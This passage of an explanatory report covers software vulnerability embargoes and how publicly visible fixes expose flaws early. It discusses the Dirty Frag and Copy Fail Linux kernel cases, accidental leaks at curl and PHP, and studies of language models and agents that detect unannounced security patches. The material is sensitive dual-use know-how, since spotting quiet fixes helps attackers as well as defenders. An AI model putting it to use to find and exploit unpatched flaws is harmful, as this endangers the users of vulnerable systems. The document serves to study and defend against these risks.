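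Many of the 94 had never been under embargo either. Somebody reported a flaw in Glances, a program for monitoring computers, on its public issue tracker in February 2017, and the maintainers kept postponing the repair from one version to the next until July 2021. In 27 cases the maintainers had given the report a low priority, worked on other things or doubted that it was a vulnerability, and 16 involved projects that had become inactive. (A flaw could fall into more than one group.) For users, the danger was the same as if an embargo had failed, because anyone could read about the flaw while the tools that warn people about vulnerable software lacked the information to flag it.

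### Issues and pull requests

Public reports of this sort are common on GitHub. *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,501 flaws from 2017 to 2023 that had CVE numbers and links to GitHub. For each flaw, it compared the dates of the earliest issue, commit and pull request with the date the CVE number or GitHub's own advisory appeared.

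| Earlier than the advisory | Share of flaws | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| A public issue describing the flaw | 42% | 39 days |
| A fix | 78% | 38 days |
| A pull request | 31% | 39 days |

For about one flaw in ten, the pull request had been open for at least 100 days. Thus curl's fix, published nearly 55 days before its advisory, was early but not remarkably so.

Liu and colleagues' 38-day gap (32 days in another passage of the same paper) is much longer than the 7-day median they give for Li and Paxson's data. They attribute the difference to how disclosure was defined. They used the date of the formal notice, while Li and Paxson used the first public mention. Medians can't simply be subtracted, but database entries typically trailed the first public mention by 27 days, which would explain most of the difference. Liu and colleagues also dated each fix from its earliest commit, even if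 the developers needed several more to finish it.

For 56% of the flaws, a fix appeared before the advisory and there was no earlier public issue. This group most resembles embargoed fixes, since the finder had presumably reported the flaw in private. The median time from first fix to advisory was 36 days. In 41% of these cases, the commit message contained words associated with vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that nearly all the messages they had classed as explicit did describe the fix as a security matter. An outsider could have recognised such a fix from its commit message, without needing a closed bug page or a gap in a mailing list as a clue.

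In another 38% of cases, the public issue came first. Some projects want this, such as GPAC, a set of multimedia tools, which asks people to report vulnerabilities on its public tracker. In GPAC, 99% of flaws had an issue before the advisory. In other projects the finder may have had little choice, since 60% of the 8,073 projects in the study offered neither a security policy nor a private way to get in touch. In projects with a policy, 30.3% of flaws became public through an issue first, compared with 44.7% in projects without one. The policies may not explain this difference, since projects that write them probably take more care in other ways too.

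The studies described so far all start from a database entry, so they can't include flaws that never received one. *Beyond CVEs* (Simion, van der Horst and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Delft University of Technology, searched for such flaws in the issue trackers of four large C++ projects. A language model trained on older bug reports flagged 640 of 41,181 issues as related to security. An expert who assesses requests for CVE numbers then reviewed the 232 flagged issues from gRPC, a framework that lets programs call one another over a network, and judged that 52 could plausibly qualify for a number. The national database listed only 11 flaws for gRPC, none of them among the 52. The project's maintainers had labelled 3 of the 52 as security issues.

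Most of the 52 flaws were of moderate severity, and the count rests on one person's judgement about one project. Simion and colleagues did not measure lead times, and a flaw without an advisory has no end date to measure to. But their result suggests that the other studies undercount flaws, at least less serious ones, because those studies' averages leave out any vulnerability that sits in an issue tracker for years without a CVE number.

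### From pull request to release

A public fix can also wait a long time for a release. Aqua Security examined this delay in *50 Shades of Vulnerabilities*, which defines a "half-day" as a flaw that is known to the maintainers and visible in public but has no fixed version yet. A "0.75-day" is a flaw that has a fixed version but no CVE number. At that stage, the scanning tools that many organisations rely on can't yet detect it.

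Dates are available for three cases. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that many Java programs use. Text4Shell was a flaw in a library for handling text. The third case was a flaw in Binwalk, a tool for examining the contents of binary files.

| | Log4Shell | Text4Shell | Binwalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request opened | 30 November 2021 | 16 July 2022 | 26 October 2022 |
| Fixed version released | 6 December 2021 | 29 September 2022 | 1 February 2023 |
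| CVE entry published | 10 December 2021 | 13 October 2022 | 26 January 2023 |
| Days from pull request to release | 6 | 75 | 98 |
| Days from release to CVE entry | 4 | 14 | −6 |

The Log4j developers received a private report on 24 November and opened a public pull request with the fix six days later. Binwalk's flaw was public from the start, and the pull request to fix it included a demonstration of the attack. The person who opened it said they could find no security policy or contact address, and that the project had handled an earlier flaw publicly.

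Binwalk's number is negative because the National Vulnerability Database published its entry six days before there was a fixed version. The entry linked to the pull request, which contained a demonstration, so the official notice itself directed readers to the details before users could install a fix. Aqua Security's researchers found signs that this happens regularly. On 5 November 2023 they checked two days' worth of database entries and found about 20 that appeared to link to a fix that no release yet contained. These were only candidates, and each would have needed checking by hand.

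They also searched about 15,000 popular GitHub projects for visible but unreleased fixes. Most results were irrelevant. About 2,200 remained after a first pass, and they narrowed these to about 50 projects that deserved a closer look. They don't report how many of the 50 had a real vulnerability. They picked the three cases with dates to make a point, so the 75 and 98 days are examples of what can happen and can't be used to estimate what is typical.

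### Forks, mirrors, test builds and packages

A fix can exist in several places besides the main repository, and some of these copies may be public sooner, though the evidence is scattered. Liu and colleagues found that 1,697 of the 16,714 flaws fixed before disclosure, about 10%, had been fixed first in a fork. Another 293 had been fixed in a side branch of the project. They consider such fixes better hidden than a commit to the main branch. That seems right for casual readers, but anyone who knows where a public fork is can read it. They give no separate lead time for these fixes.

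Many kernel maintainers keep public repositories, where patches wait until Torvalds collects them. Kroah-Hartman told Ramsauer and colleagues that some security fixes reach Torvalds by private email or as a packaged set of commits, and others through a maintainer's repository. The first two routes leave no public trace, but fixes in a maintainer's repository can be read there before they reach the main one. Ramsauer and colleagues note that this would give an attacker extra time, but their figures don't include that time because they dated the fixes from the main repository.

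Test builds can also carry a fix early. At the time of the Firefox study, many volunteers ran nightly versions of the browser, which Mozilla built from the public repository. These volunteers therefore received working builds containing security fixes before the official update. Barth and colleagues describe this as a benefit because volunteers found faults in the fixes. The researchers did not examine whether the builds revealed anything that the commits had not.

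Distributions are the least clear case. Ubuntu and Debian sometimes applied a kernel fix before it was public, but the dates in their records, like other commit dates, don't show when the fix became visible, because the package may have stayed private until the embargo ended. Li and Paxson removed duplicate copies of repositories from their data, so they can't show whether a fix ever appeared in a mirror before the original. None of these studies gives lead times for mirrors, test builds or packages, so they don't establish how much such copies add to the exposure window.

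### Did attackers look?

The studies show that fixes were often visible early and that a determined outsider could have recognised some of them. They don't show whether attackers did, because reading a public repository leaves no public record of who read it or why. Barth and colleagues calculated the days of added exposure for a hypothetical attacker.

Their paper also reports that "blackhats" in the Metasploit project, which makes the attack toolkit, had recently used links to closed bugs to find Firefox fixes, and that this was why Mozilla began to obscure its descriptions. The only source cited is a 2009 personal communication from Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, who was in a good position to know. The paper doesn't say which flaws were involved or whether anyone was attacked. More than a decade later, Aqua Security's researchers wrote that they had no concrete evidence of attackers collecting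 half-day flaws, though they thought it reasonable to assume that some did.

Records of attacks don't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues cite research in which attack code existed for 23% of flaws within a week of the patch's release and for half within a month, but this measures how fast people work after a release, when the advisory may already be out. They also cite a study by Bilge and others that monitored 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Those attackers might have read a fix, but they might equally have found the flaws themselves or bought them from someone who had. An attack that began only after the fix became public would suggest that the attacker had used the fix, but two people can find the same flaw independently within hours of each other, as happened with Dirty Frag. The clearest evidence would be an attacker's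 own account of starting from the commit, like the one SiCk gave.

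## What happened when embargoes met public development?

Dirty Frag, the kernel flaw SiCk wrote about, became public on 7 May 2026, eight days after Copy Fail, another serious Linux kernel flaw that gave an attacker the same control over a machine. The kernel's developers published both fixes before anyone announced the flaws. Nobody remarked on the Copy Fail fix for four weeks, but an outsider turned the Dirty Frag fix into an attack within days.

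### Copy Fail

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, discovered Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The kernel's developers received the report on 23 March 2026 and published a fix on 1 April. The public announcement came on 29 April with a working attack. By 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

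Anyone could have read the fix during those 28 days, but nobody publicly pointed out what it was for. The large number of kernel fixes probably helped to hide it. The CVE stream grew by 168 entries on a single day, so even someone who looked only at acknowledged flaws had a lot to read.

The fix was just as easy for the distributions to miss, and they were unprepared when the announcement came. A distribution that doesn't know why a commit matters has little reason to ship it before other commits. Kroah-Hartman had defended quiet fixes because they give users time to update, but these four weeks could help only people whose systems received the fix, and many people get their kernel from a distribution.

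This case was a visible repair, one of the three things people call a leak. There is no sign that an insider talked or that an outsider understood the commit early. The lack of signs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an attacker who had understood the commit would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Dirty Frag

Copy Fail also led to the discovery of Dirty Frag. Kim wrote that it motivated him to start the research, in a passage that john_strinlai copied to the forum Hacker News. Kim reported his first finding on the day of the Copy Fail announcement.

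One of Dirty Frag's two flaws is in the kernel's code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other is in its code for RxRPC, a protocol used by a shared file system. *Dirty Frag*, an article by Laovakul and Pawanawiwat for the security consultancy Reconix, gives the fullest chronology. The table combines this chronology with the times of the two messages Kim sent on 7 May, in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
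|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately and posts a patch to the kernel's public networking list |
| 30 April | Kim does the same for the IPsec flaw; nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen reports that flaw too |
| 4 May | Chen posts a different patch for the IPsec flaw, and the developers later adopt its approach |
| 5 May | The IPsec fix enters a public kernel tree |
| 7 May, 15:01 | Kim notifies linux-distros and asks for five days of secrecy |
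| 7 May, hour unknown | A third party publishes an attack on the IPsec flaw |
| 7 May, 18:59 | Kim publishes his full account and his own attack |
| 8 May | The IPsec fix enters the main kernel repository |
| 12 May | Planned date of disclosure |

The first public traces were the patches Kim posted on 29 and 30 April. When he told the distributions about the flaws, the patches had already been public for eight and seven days. If the embargo had held until 12 May, the distributions would have had five days' warning, but the patches would have been public for nearly two weeks.

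Accounts differ on when the IPsec fix reached a public repository. Kim dated the commit to 5 May, and SiCk wrote that a maintainer had pushed it to the networking developers' public repository that day. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat wrote that it arrived there on 7 May. The two dates may refer to different steps, since a commit can be dated earlier than it is published. The date affects estimates of how quickly SiCk worked, but the patch was on the mailing list before either date.

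Laovakul and Pawanawiwat blame the procedure. They say no fix can enter the kernel without public review, so a reporter who follows the rules exposes the flaw before the distributions hear of it. This is too strong, because Ramsauer and colleagues found kernel fixes that had not been discussed publicly, but it does describe how Kim handled the IPsec flaw. He reported it to the kernel's security team, posted his patches for review, and went to linux-distros only once the developers had settled on a fix.

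#### A broken embargo?

The closed list had Kim's details for 3 hours and 58 minutes before he published them. He had agreed with its members to do this if a third party published an attack during the embargo. His public message said that the embargo had been broken, and early coverage repeated this. The Record quoted him referring to "an unrelated third party" whose identity was unknown. Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, wrote of an "unfortunate embargo breach". Help Net Security called it a third-party leak. Because the attack appeared the same day the closed list received the details, a reader could easily have concluded that a list member had passed them on.

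SiCk disputed this about four hours after Kim's announcement, in the message that traced one attack to the public commit. SiCk later told iTnews, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). SiCk also said that no AI had helped with the discovery.

Brad Spengler, a security researcher, had already called the commit "copyfail-class" in public, so SiCk did not have to pick it out of the hundreds that enter the kernel each day before working out how to attack systems that lacked the fix. Spengler often links to kernel commits without comment, according to the blog post *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), and such a link typically means that the commit fixes a vulnerability its message doesn't mention.

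Spengler's comparison also suggests why people noticed this fix but not the Copy Fail fix. In early April, there was no well-known flaw of the same kind to compare a commit with. By May, people who had just studied Copy Fail knew what a related fix might look like. With only two cases, this explanation is no more than plausible, but if it is right, announcing one flaw makes quiet fixes for similar flaws harder to hide.

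James added in a reply to SiCk the next morning that the episode showed how quickly people were turning fixes into attacks. If the commit became public on 5 May, SiCk needed at most two days to turn it into an attack.

Others blamed the kernel's developers. In the Hacker News thread, a user called alecco argued that the developers had broken the embargo themselves by publishing the fix. Openwall's general rule would support that view, but under the kernel exception, publishing the fix did not breach the agreement. The published fix still gave Spengler and SiCk all they needed.

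According to SiCk, an outsider worked out the purpose of a publicly visible fix in the Dirty Frag case. This may not explain every early publication. SiCk spoke only of "at least one" of the attacks in circulation, and gave the date it went online but not the hour. Kim did not name the third party. The third party's attack and SiCk's both concerned only the IPsec flaw, so they may be the same, but somebody else could have published one on the same day, working from the commit, the mailing list or a confidential source.

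Chen, as a second finder, could also have made the flaw public without breaking a promise. jefftk cites the nine-hour gap between the two reports as a reason to doubt long embargoes. Kim's patch went to the public list on the same day as both reports, so the gap alone does not prove that Chen found the flaw independently. However, both jefftk and the Reconix article treat the discovery as Chen's own.

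#### What the early publication cost

Kim announced that no distribution had patches. About nine hours later, Daniel Tang replied on oss-security with a list of public commits and asked whether they were enough to fix the flaw. The fix for the IPsec flaw had been public for days, but someone who followed a security list closely could not tell whether it was complete.

AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing almost immediately. When Laovakul and Pawanawiwat wrote, Ubuntu, Debian, Red Hat, SUSE and others were still preparing theirs, and the main kernel had no fix for the RxRPC flaw. Until updates arrived, administrators could disable the affected parts of the kernel, but this stopped some encrypted connections from working. Dirty Frag also had no CVE numbers until the kernel's developers assigned them on 8 May, so, as Tok pointed out, an organisation whose tools track flaws by those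 numbers would not have seen it before then.

It is harder to say whether anyone was attacked as a result. On 8 May Microsoft reported "limited in-the-wild activity" that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, but didn't distinguish between them. Both SiCk's attack and Kim's were public by then.

The agreement to publish everything also had a drawback. The third party had revealed only the IPsec flaw, while Kim's account also explained how to exploit the RxRPC flaw. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat still consider full publication the less bad option, because defenders could work from one authoritative account instead of piecing together other people's attacks. The distributions' maintainers, who stood to lose most from publication, asked Kim to publish. His RxRPC patch had also been on a public list since 29 April, so that flaw was not well hidden anyway.

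The fix for Dirty Frag may have introduced another flaw. On 13 May James told oss-security that a group called v12-security had disclosed "Fragnesia". Kim concluded that the IPsec fix of 5 May had accidentally made it possible, which would mean that systems were vulnerable for about nine days. The group itself wrote that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did, and Solar Designer asked which account was right. Another subscriber, Jan Schaumann, understood that the group had put its code on GitHub without warning the kernel's developers or the distributions. If so, Fragnesia was never under embargo. One argument for working in public is that more people can review a patch, but if Kim is right, no reviewer caught this problem in time.

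### Earlier embargoes that a fix undermined

Public fixes had exposed embargoed flaws long before 2026, although the older cases are less well documented. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* mentions Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that researchers announced in January 2018. According to the post, one vendor quietly put fixes in its public repository before the agreed date, thinking that nobody would recognise them as security fixes. If so, an outsider inferred the flaw from a visible fix, as happened with Dirty Frag. The post doesn't name the vendor or give the dates, so it's unclear how much warning the fixes gave.

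It also lists KRACK, a set of flaws in Wi-Fi encryption. OpenBSD, one of the affected operating systems, published its fixes before other vendors had theirs. When many vendors share a flaw, the first to publish a fix can expose the customers of all the others, even if it protects its own users better.

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether an embargo has been breached. Dell once released a fix for a flaw in AMD's start-up software and linked to an AMD notice that didn't mention the flaw's CVE number. Dell might have used the wrong number, fixed a flaw of its own or published before AMD was ready. The blogger couldn't establish which, so a list of known embargo breaches will miss or miscount such cases.

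### Disclosures by mistake

In other cases, the people keeping the secret published it themselves. Stenberg's *Oops, I spilled the beans* (2022) describes how this happened at curl. On 9 June 2022 he saved drafts of four security advisories in the wrong branch of his copy of the project's website files. Five days later somebody pointed out that a file on the site lacked an expiry date. Stenberg fixed the file and pushed the change to the public repository without checking what else he was pushing, which published the four drafts too.

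Stenberg noticed the mistake on 18 June, when he sat down to polish the drafts. They were about 90% finished and explained the problems and the solutions. Anyone who browsed the repository or downloaded a fresh copy could read them, though they did not appear as ordinary pages on the website. Nobody had reported the mistake, and Stenberg found no links to the drafts when he searched the web for the CVE numbers.

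Curl's security team brought the next release forward from 1 July to 27 June. Stenberg wanted to give the distros list a few days to prepare, and the Swedish midsummer holiday fell in between. The drafts were therefore public for 13 days before the release instead of 17. He wrote that it was the first such mistake in many years of working this way.

This was an accidental disclosure by an insider. It was potentially more serious than an early commit because an advisory describes the flaw, so readers don't have to infer it. Stenberg was probably right that few people would have looked there, but the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody did.

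Another insider made a similar mistake with a group of flaws called LogoFAIL. Phoenix Technologies, which makes the software that starts many computers, published its advisory on 28 November 2023, eight days before the agreed date of 6 December, and later took it down.

A larger apparent mistake followed on 20 and 21 October 2026, when the Zero Day Initiative sent reports of six Linux flaws to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*. The initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, collects flaws from researchers and reports them to the people who can fix them. Mascellino doesn't explain how the reports reached public lists, but the initiative normally keeps them private while a fix is being prepared, so it looks like an error.

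Five of the flaws were in the kernel and the sixth was in ConnMan, a program that manages network connections. The public details varied from only a report title for one flaw to a working attack for another, which had neither a CVE number nor a fix in the main kernel. That flaw was in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. TuxCare, a company that supports Linux systems, used the attack to take full control of machines running AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

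By 23 October AlmaLinux was testing patched kernels but had not released them for general use. The next day the security company Sysdig reported that several of the six still had no fix in any released kernel. Sysdig knew of no attacks at that point.

An insider disclosed this too, and no public fix had prompted it. Stenberg's drafts had been somewhere few people looked, but a mailing list sends each message to every subscriber, and the sender can't recall it. The kernel's developers also couldn't shorten the period of danger by releasing early, because they had no fix ready for several of the flaws.

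### A leak after the first attack

In the same week, somebody leaked news of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a majority of websites. The PHP developers planned to publish the details and fixes at 14:00 GMT on 21 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that on 20 October a Hacker News user posted the two CVE numbers and wrote that the flaws would let an attacker take over a server.

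The post gave the wrong disclosure date, 22 October, and rated the severity 10 out of 10, where the PHP developers had settled on 9.2. These errors suggest that the user heard the news second-hand, but Poireault doesn't identify the source. The CVE numbers were real and supposed to be secret, so an insider had probably broken confidence by sharing them. Nobody seems to have learned of the flaws from a public fix, but the researcher Kevin Beaumont did use PHP's public test builds to predict which version numbers would contain the fixes.

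The PHP developers kept to their planned date but said they might release the fixes sooner if details came out or attacks began. Meanwhile, the European Union's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to install the fixes. The leak gave everyone, including defenders, nearly a day's notice.

Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the forum post, so the post can't have caused them. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone who knew. Mass attacks started only after the PHP developers released the fixes.

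## Can software pick out a quiet fix among ordinary changes?

Spengler and SiCk recognised the Dirty Frag fix by reading it. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build software that can tell whether a change to a program fixes a security flaw, mainly to protect users. Scanning tools rely on advisory databases, so they can't warn users about a fix that nobody announces, and many fixes never get an advisory. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, cite earlier research in which advisories came a median of 25 days after the patch.

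*From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the harm a quiet fix can do. CVE-2024-11680 was fixed in May 2023, but its CVE entry appeared only in November 2024. By then, attackers had exploited the flaw widely, and most affected systems were still vulnerable. With a tool that recognised the fix in 2023, users could have learned that they needed to update 18 months earlier, but attackers could also have used it to find the flaw.

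The earliest tools searched commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug", according to the history in *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026). Later researchers trained statistical programs on messages and code together, much as Barth and colleagues ranked Firefox patches without their descriptions. Neural networks became common around 2019, and large language models followed.

### Rare fixes and false alarms

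The share of a detector's alarms that are right depends on how rare security repairs are. Suppose a project makes 10,000 changes, 30 of which are security repairs, and a detector catches 90% of the repairs and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It finds 27 repairs and raises about 499 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are right. If 300 of the changes are repairs, the same detector finds 270 and raises 485 false alarms, so about 36% of its alarms are right.

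Software whose alarms are right 5% of the time can still be useful. Someone prepared to check every alarm would read 526 changes instead of 10,000 and miss only three fixes. But a service that passed the alarms straight to users would send them 18 false warnings for each real one, and they would probably start ignoring them all.

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which fixes are much more common. In the four collections that Loose and colleagues assembled, between 32% and 38% of the commits were labelled as fixes. If a third of the 10,000 changes were fixes, 90% of the invented detector's alarms would be correct. Among the Firefox 3 patches that Barth and colleagues studied, about one in 116 was a security fix. At that rate, between 13% and 14% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

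*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) measured this effect on a related task, spotting commits that introduce flaws. About half the commits in its first test data, taken from the video toolkit FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, introduced flaws. On data with a realistic share of such commits, the main score was 89% to 98% lower.

### What gives a fix away

A detector can use both the developer's message and the code in a commit. To separate their effects, Loose and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets, containing more than 180,000 commits, and trained 270 models on the data. The table gives results for CodeBERT, a small model that many earlier studies used. The F1 score combines the share of fixes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

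| What the model read | F1, familiar projects | F1, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Code only | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The model did almost as well when given only the commit message as when given the whole commit. Part of that success is circular, because the people who built some of the datasets found the fixes by searching messages for telltale words. A developer who wants to keep a fix quiet leaves those words out. Scores also fell on projects the model had not seen in training, which suggests it had learned patterns specific to the projects it was trained on.

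Loose and colleagues then set a stricter test for models that read only code, allowing them to flag at most 0.5% of ordinary changes. Every model they had trained missed at least 80% of the fixes. In the project with 30 fixes among 10,000 changes, a detector that caught 20% of fixes at that limit would find six and raise about 50 false alarms. With 300 fixes, it would find 60 and raise about 49 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be correct.

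The evidence needed to recognize a security fix often lay outside the change itself. In the dataset with the most reliable labels, 54% of the missed fixes that the researchers examined from their largest model had no decisive sign in the diff. The security experts who checked commits by hand spent most of their time working out how the surrounding program behaved. Giving the models more of the surrounding code did not reliably improve their results.

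Wrong labels account for some of the apparent failures. In a sample of 200 commits, about 91% of the supposed fixes with a CVE number were genuine, but only 29% of those without one repaired a flaw that an attacker could plausibly exploit. Some commits labelled as ordinary were actually security fixes, so correctly flagging them counted as an error.

These results don't show how well detectors find fixes that nobody announces. The most reliable labels come from flaws with CVE numbers, and Loose and colleagues warn that quiet fixes probably look different. The results also don't show the most that the strongest AI models can do. The researchers tried some of these models, but when they showed Claude Opus 4.7 only a diff, it repeatedly replied with the correct CVE number or commit identifier. It had apparently memorised the answers, so they could not use old fixes to measure how well it recognises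 new ones.

In *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, Islam and Zacchiroli (2026) examined how much developers reveal in their commit messages. They repeated an earlier study using 50,673 messages from fixes listed in public vulnerability databases, and graded each message by which of six kinds of information it contained, such as a vulnerability number, a severity or a word associated with security. No message earned the top grade, "excellent", which required all six.

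| Grade | GitHub | Other hosting sites |
|---|---|---|
| Good or very good | 10% | 37% |
| Medium | 31% | 42% |
| Poor or very poor | 59% | 22% |

About 16% of the GitHub messages were rated "very poor", meaning they contained none of the six kinds of information. Messages on GitHub have also become less informative. The share rated "good" was 9.9% up to August 2022 and 8.2% once the researchers added messages up to October 2025.

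About 39% of the Linux kernel's messages were "good", although its developers avoid announcing security fixes. This is possibly because they explain bugs at length, and a longer message is more likely to contain a word on the researchers' list. The grades therefore don't show how often a reader would realise that a message concerned security. All the fixes also eventually entered a public database, so the sample leaves out the quietest ones.

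### Language models and agents

Han and colleagues tested six general-purpose language models in three arrangements. In the simplest, the model judged the changed code alone. In the second, it also received the commit message and any CVE number. In the third, it worked as an agent, meaning it could request more information over several rounds before answering.

The test data came from PatchDB, a collection of about 12,000 security fixes and 23,000 other changes from 313 open-source projects. Han and colleagues say it covers only C and C++ code, and some of its fixes are artificial variants of real ones. The table compares GPT-4o, one of the better models in the study, with three older detectors. The middle column is calculated from other scores in the paper.

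| Detector | Fixes caught | Ordinary changes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, code only | 53% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with message and CVE number | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 41% | 14% |
| RepoSPD | 58% | 15% |
| VCMatch | 78% | 33% |
| PatchFinder | 94% | 46% |

The agent raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o did in the other arrangements, but it missed more fixes. Han and colleagues emphasise that 86% of its alarms were correct. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which would put the share at about 60% if a third of the test items were fixes, as in PatchDB. In the project with 30 repairs among 10,000 changes, only about 1% of the alarms from each detector in the table would be correct.

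Only the code-only setup clearly resembles the search for an unannounced fix. A CVE number is almost enough to identify a fix, since ordinary changes don't have one, yet it made little difference to GPT-4o's results. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which may have hurt the performance of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 because they normally reason at length before answering. The study is therefore weak evidence about what such models can do.

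Favia, the agent that Storhaug and colleagues built, takes the published description of a flaw and looks for the commit that fixed it. This helps a distribution's maintainers find the repair after they have read an advisory, but it can't reveal an unannounced fix because Favia needs that description to start.

Storhaug and colleagues drew on more than 8 million commits from 3,708 repositories. In one test the wrong answers were chosen at random, and in a harder one they resembled the right answer. Favia's F1 score was between 0.72 and 0.87 on the random set, depending on which language model it used, and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the harder set. The scores of two rival systems that also used language models fell by a similar amount. In its best result on the harder set, Favia accepted 98% of the correct commits, but only 39% of the commits it accepted were correct.

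Even the harder set was easier than a live repository, because an older program had already reduced each search to ten candidates. Favia could not recover a fix that this program had discarded. The program kept 48% of the fixes according to one passage of the paper, but the counts in another passage work out to 58%.

*Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how many commits there can be to search without such a shortlist. For each of 10,407 known flaws, the researchers counted the commits in the range of versions where the fix had to be. The median was 70 and the mean 302, and for the Linux kernel the mean was 1,832. On a test set of 750 flaws, the best trained detector's first choice was right about 23% of the time. A tool that followed links from vulnerability websites was right about 53% of the time, but it depended on someone having already published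 a link to the fix.

### When security fixes become common

jefftk argues that AI has made it more worthwhile to watch public commits. Because AI tools are finding so many flaws, a larger share of changes are security fixes, and a model can examine each change at little cost. In the invented project, a larger share was enough to raise the proportion of correct alarms from 5% to 36%.

There is good evidence that the number of known flaws has grown. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a model unusually good at finding flaws. By June 2026, these companies were disclosing more than four times as many flaws per month as they averaged in 2025. If repairs in the invented project also rose fourfold, from 30 to 120, about 18% of the detector's alarms would be right.

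That calculation assumes the number of ordinary changes stays the same. If developers also use AI to write much more ordinary code, the share of security fixes will grow more slowly or might not grow at all. Mosk counted disclosed flaws, many in products whose code is not public, so the study doesn't show how the mix of commits in open-source projects has changed.

The cost of examining a commit seems manageable. Storhaug and colleagues estimated that Favia would cost about $0.13 per commit at February 2026 prices for a leading commercial model. Ramsauer and colleagues counted roughly 215 kernel commits a day, so examining them all would cost about $28 a day. However, Favia needs a description of the flaw, so this is only a guide to the cost of having a model study a change closely.

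jefftk's own test, in which three AI models agreed about one kernel fix only when they had its identifier, can't tell us how accurate such monitoring would be. He presented the diff-only version as a picture of a possible future in which projects still publish their changes immediately but with less context. He told readers not to put much stock in the comparison between models, and since he included no ordinary changes, the test gives no false-alarm rate.

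A talk at the security conference BSidesSF (2025) offers more direct evidence that software can help find unannounced fixes. The speakers used language models to monitor the public changelogs (lists of what changed between versions) of popular open-source projects, and security engineers checked the results. The speakers said they found more than 600 vulnerabilities, most of which had never been reported. A quarter were of high or critical severity.

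Unlike PatchDB, this work covered projects in current use, and the team was looking for fixes that lacked an advisory. But the abstract doesn't give the number of alarms the engineers rejected or the number of fixes the models missed, so it can't supply either rate in the worked example. A changelog also normally comes with a release, when users can already install the fix, so the finding is more relevant to missing advisories than to fixes that become public before a release.

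### From public fix to attack

*PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating demonstrations of attacks, measured part of the time users have once a fix is public. It examined 31,935 CVE entries that linked to a patch on GitHub, using data from June 2026. In 97.1% of cases, the fix was dated earlier than the CVE entry, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. These dates are open to the same doubts as those in Li and Paxson's study.

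Other studies measure the time until an attack, but they generally count from the CVE entry or a packaged update. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses the European Union's vulnerability database. It reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 to between 3 and 11 days, depending on severity, for those published in 2024–2026.

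Some of that fall must come from the method. The researchers collected their data in July 2026, so a flaw published in early 2026 could not have taken 550 days to be exploited. The recent group therefore includes only flaws that attackers exploited fairly quickly, and its median will rise as slower attacks appear. This comparison exaggerates the change, though attackers may well have become much faster.

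In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of Luxembourg's national computer incident response centre explain why exact figures are hard to obtain. They collected records for 3,758 flaws that attackers had reportedly exploited, and only 590 (15.7%) had a dated patch. Most of the patch dates came from Red Hat or Microsoft, so for an open-source library the date is usually when a distributor shipped the fix, which may be months after the project released it.

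The attack dates are even less reliable. For 2,401 of the flaws, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, and the attacks may have begun long before. Only 875 had a date based on a first-hand observation. In an earlier version of the data, 40% of the supposed attack dates were the dates when someone published attack code.

After setting aside unreliable or indistinguishable dates, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 307 flaws whose patch came before the recorded attack, by a median of 188 days. The median fell to 128 days when they removed attack dates taken from Telegram posts. They also cite a study by Mandiant, Google's security business, of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 and known at the time of the study to have been exploited. It reported an average time to exploitation of five days. The gap between five days and 188 depends heavily on which flaws and dates the researchers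 counted, so neither is a safe estimate of how long a newly published fix will go unexploited.

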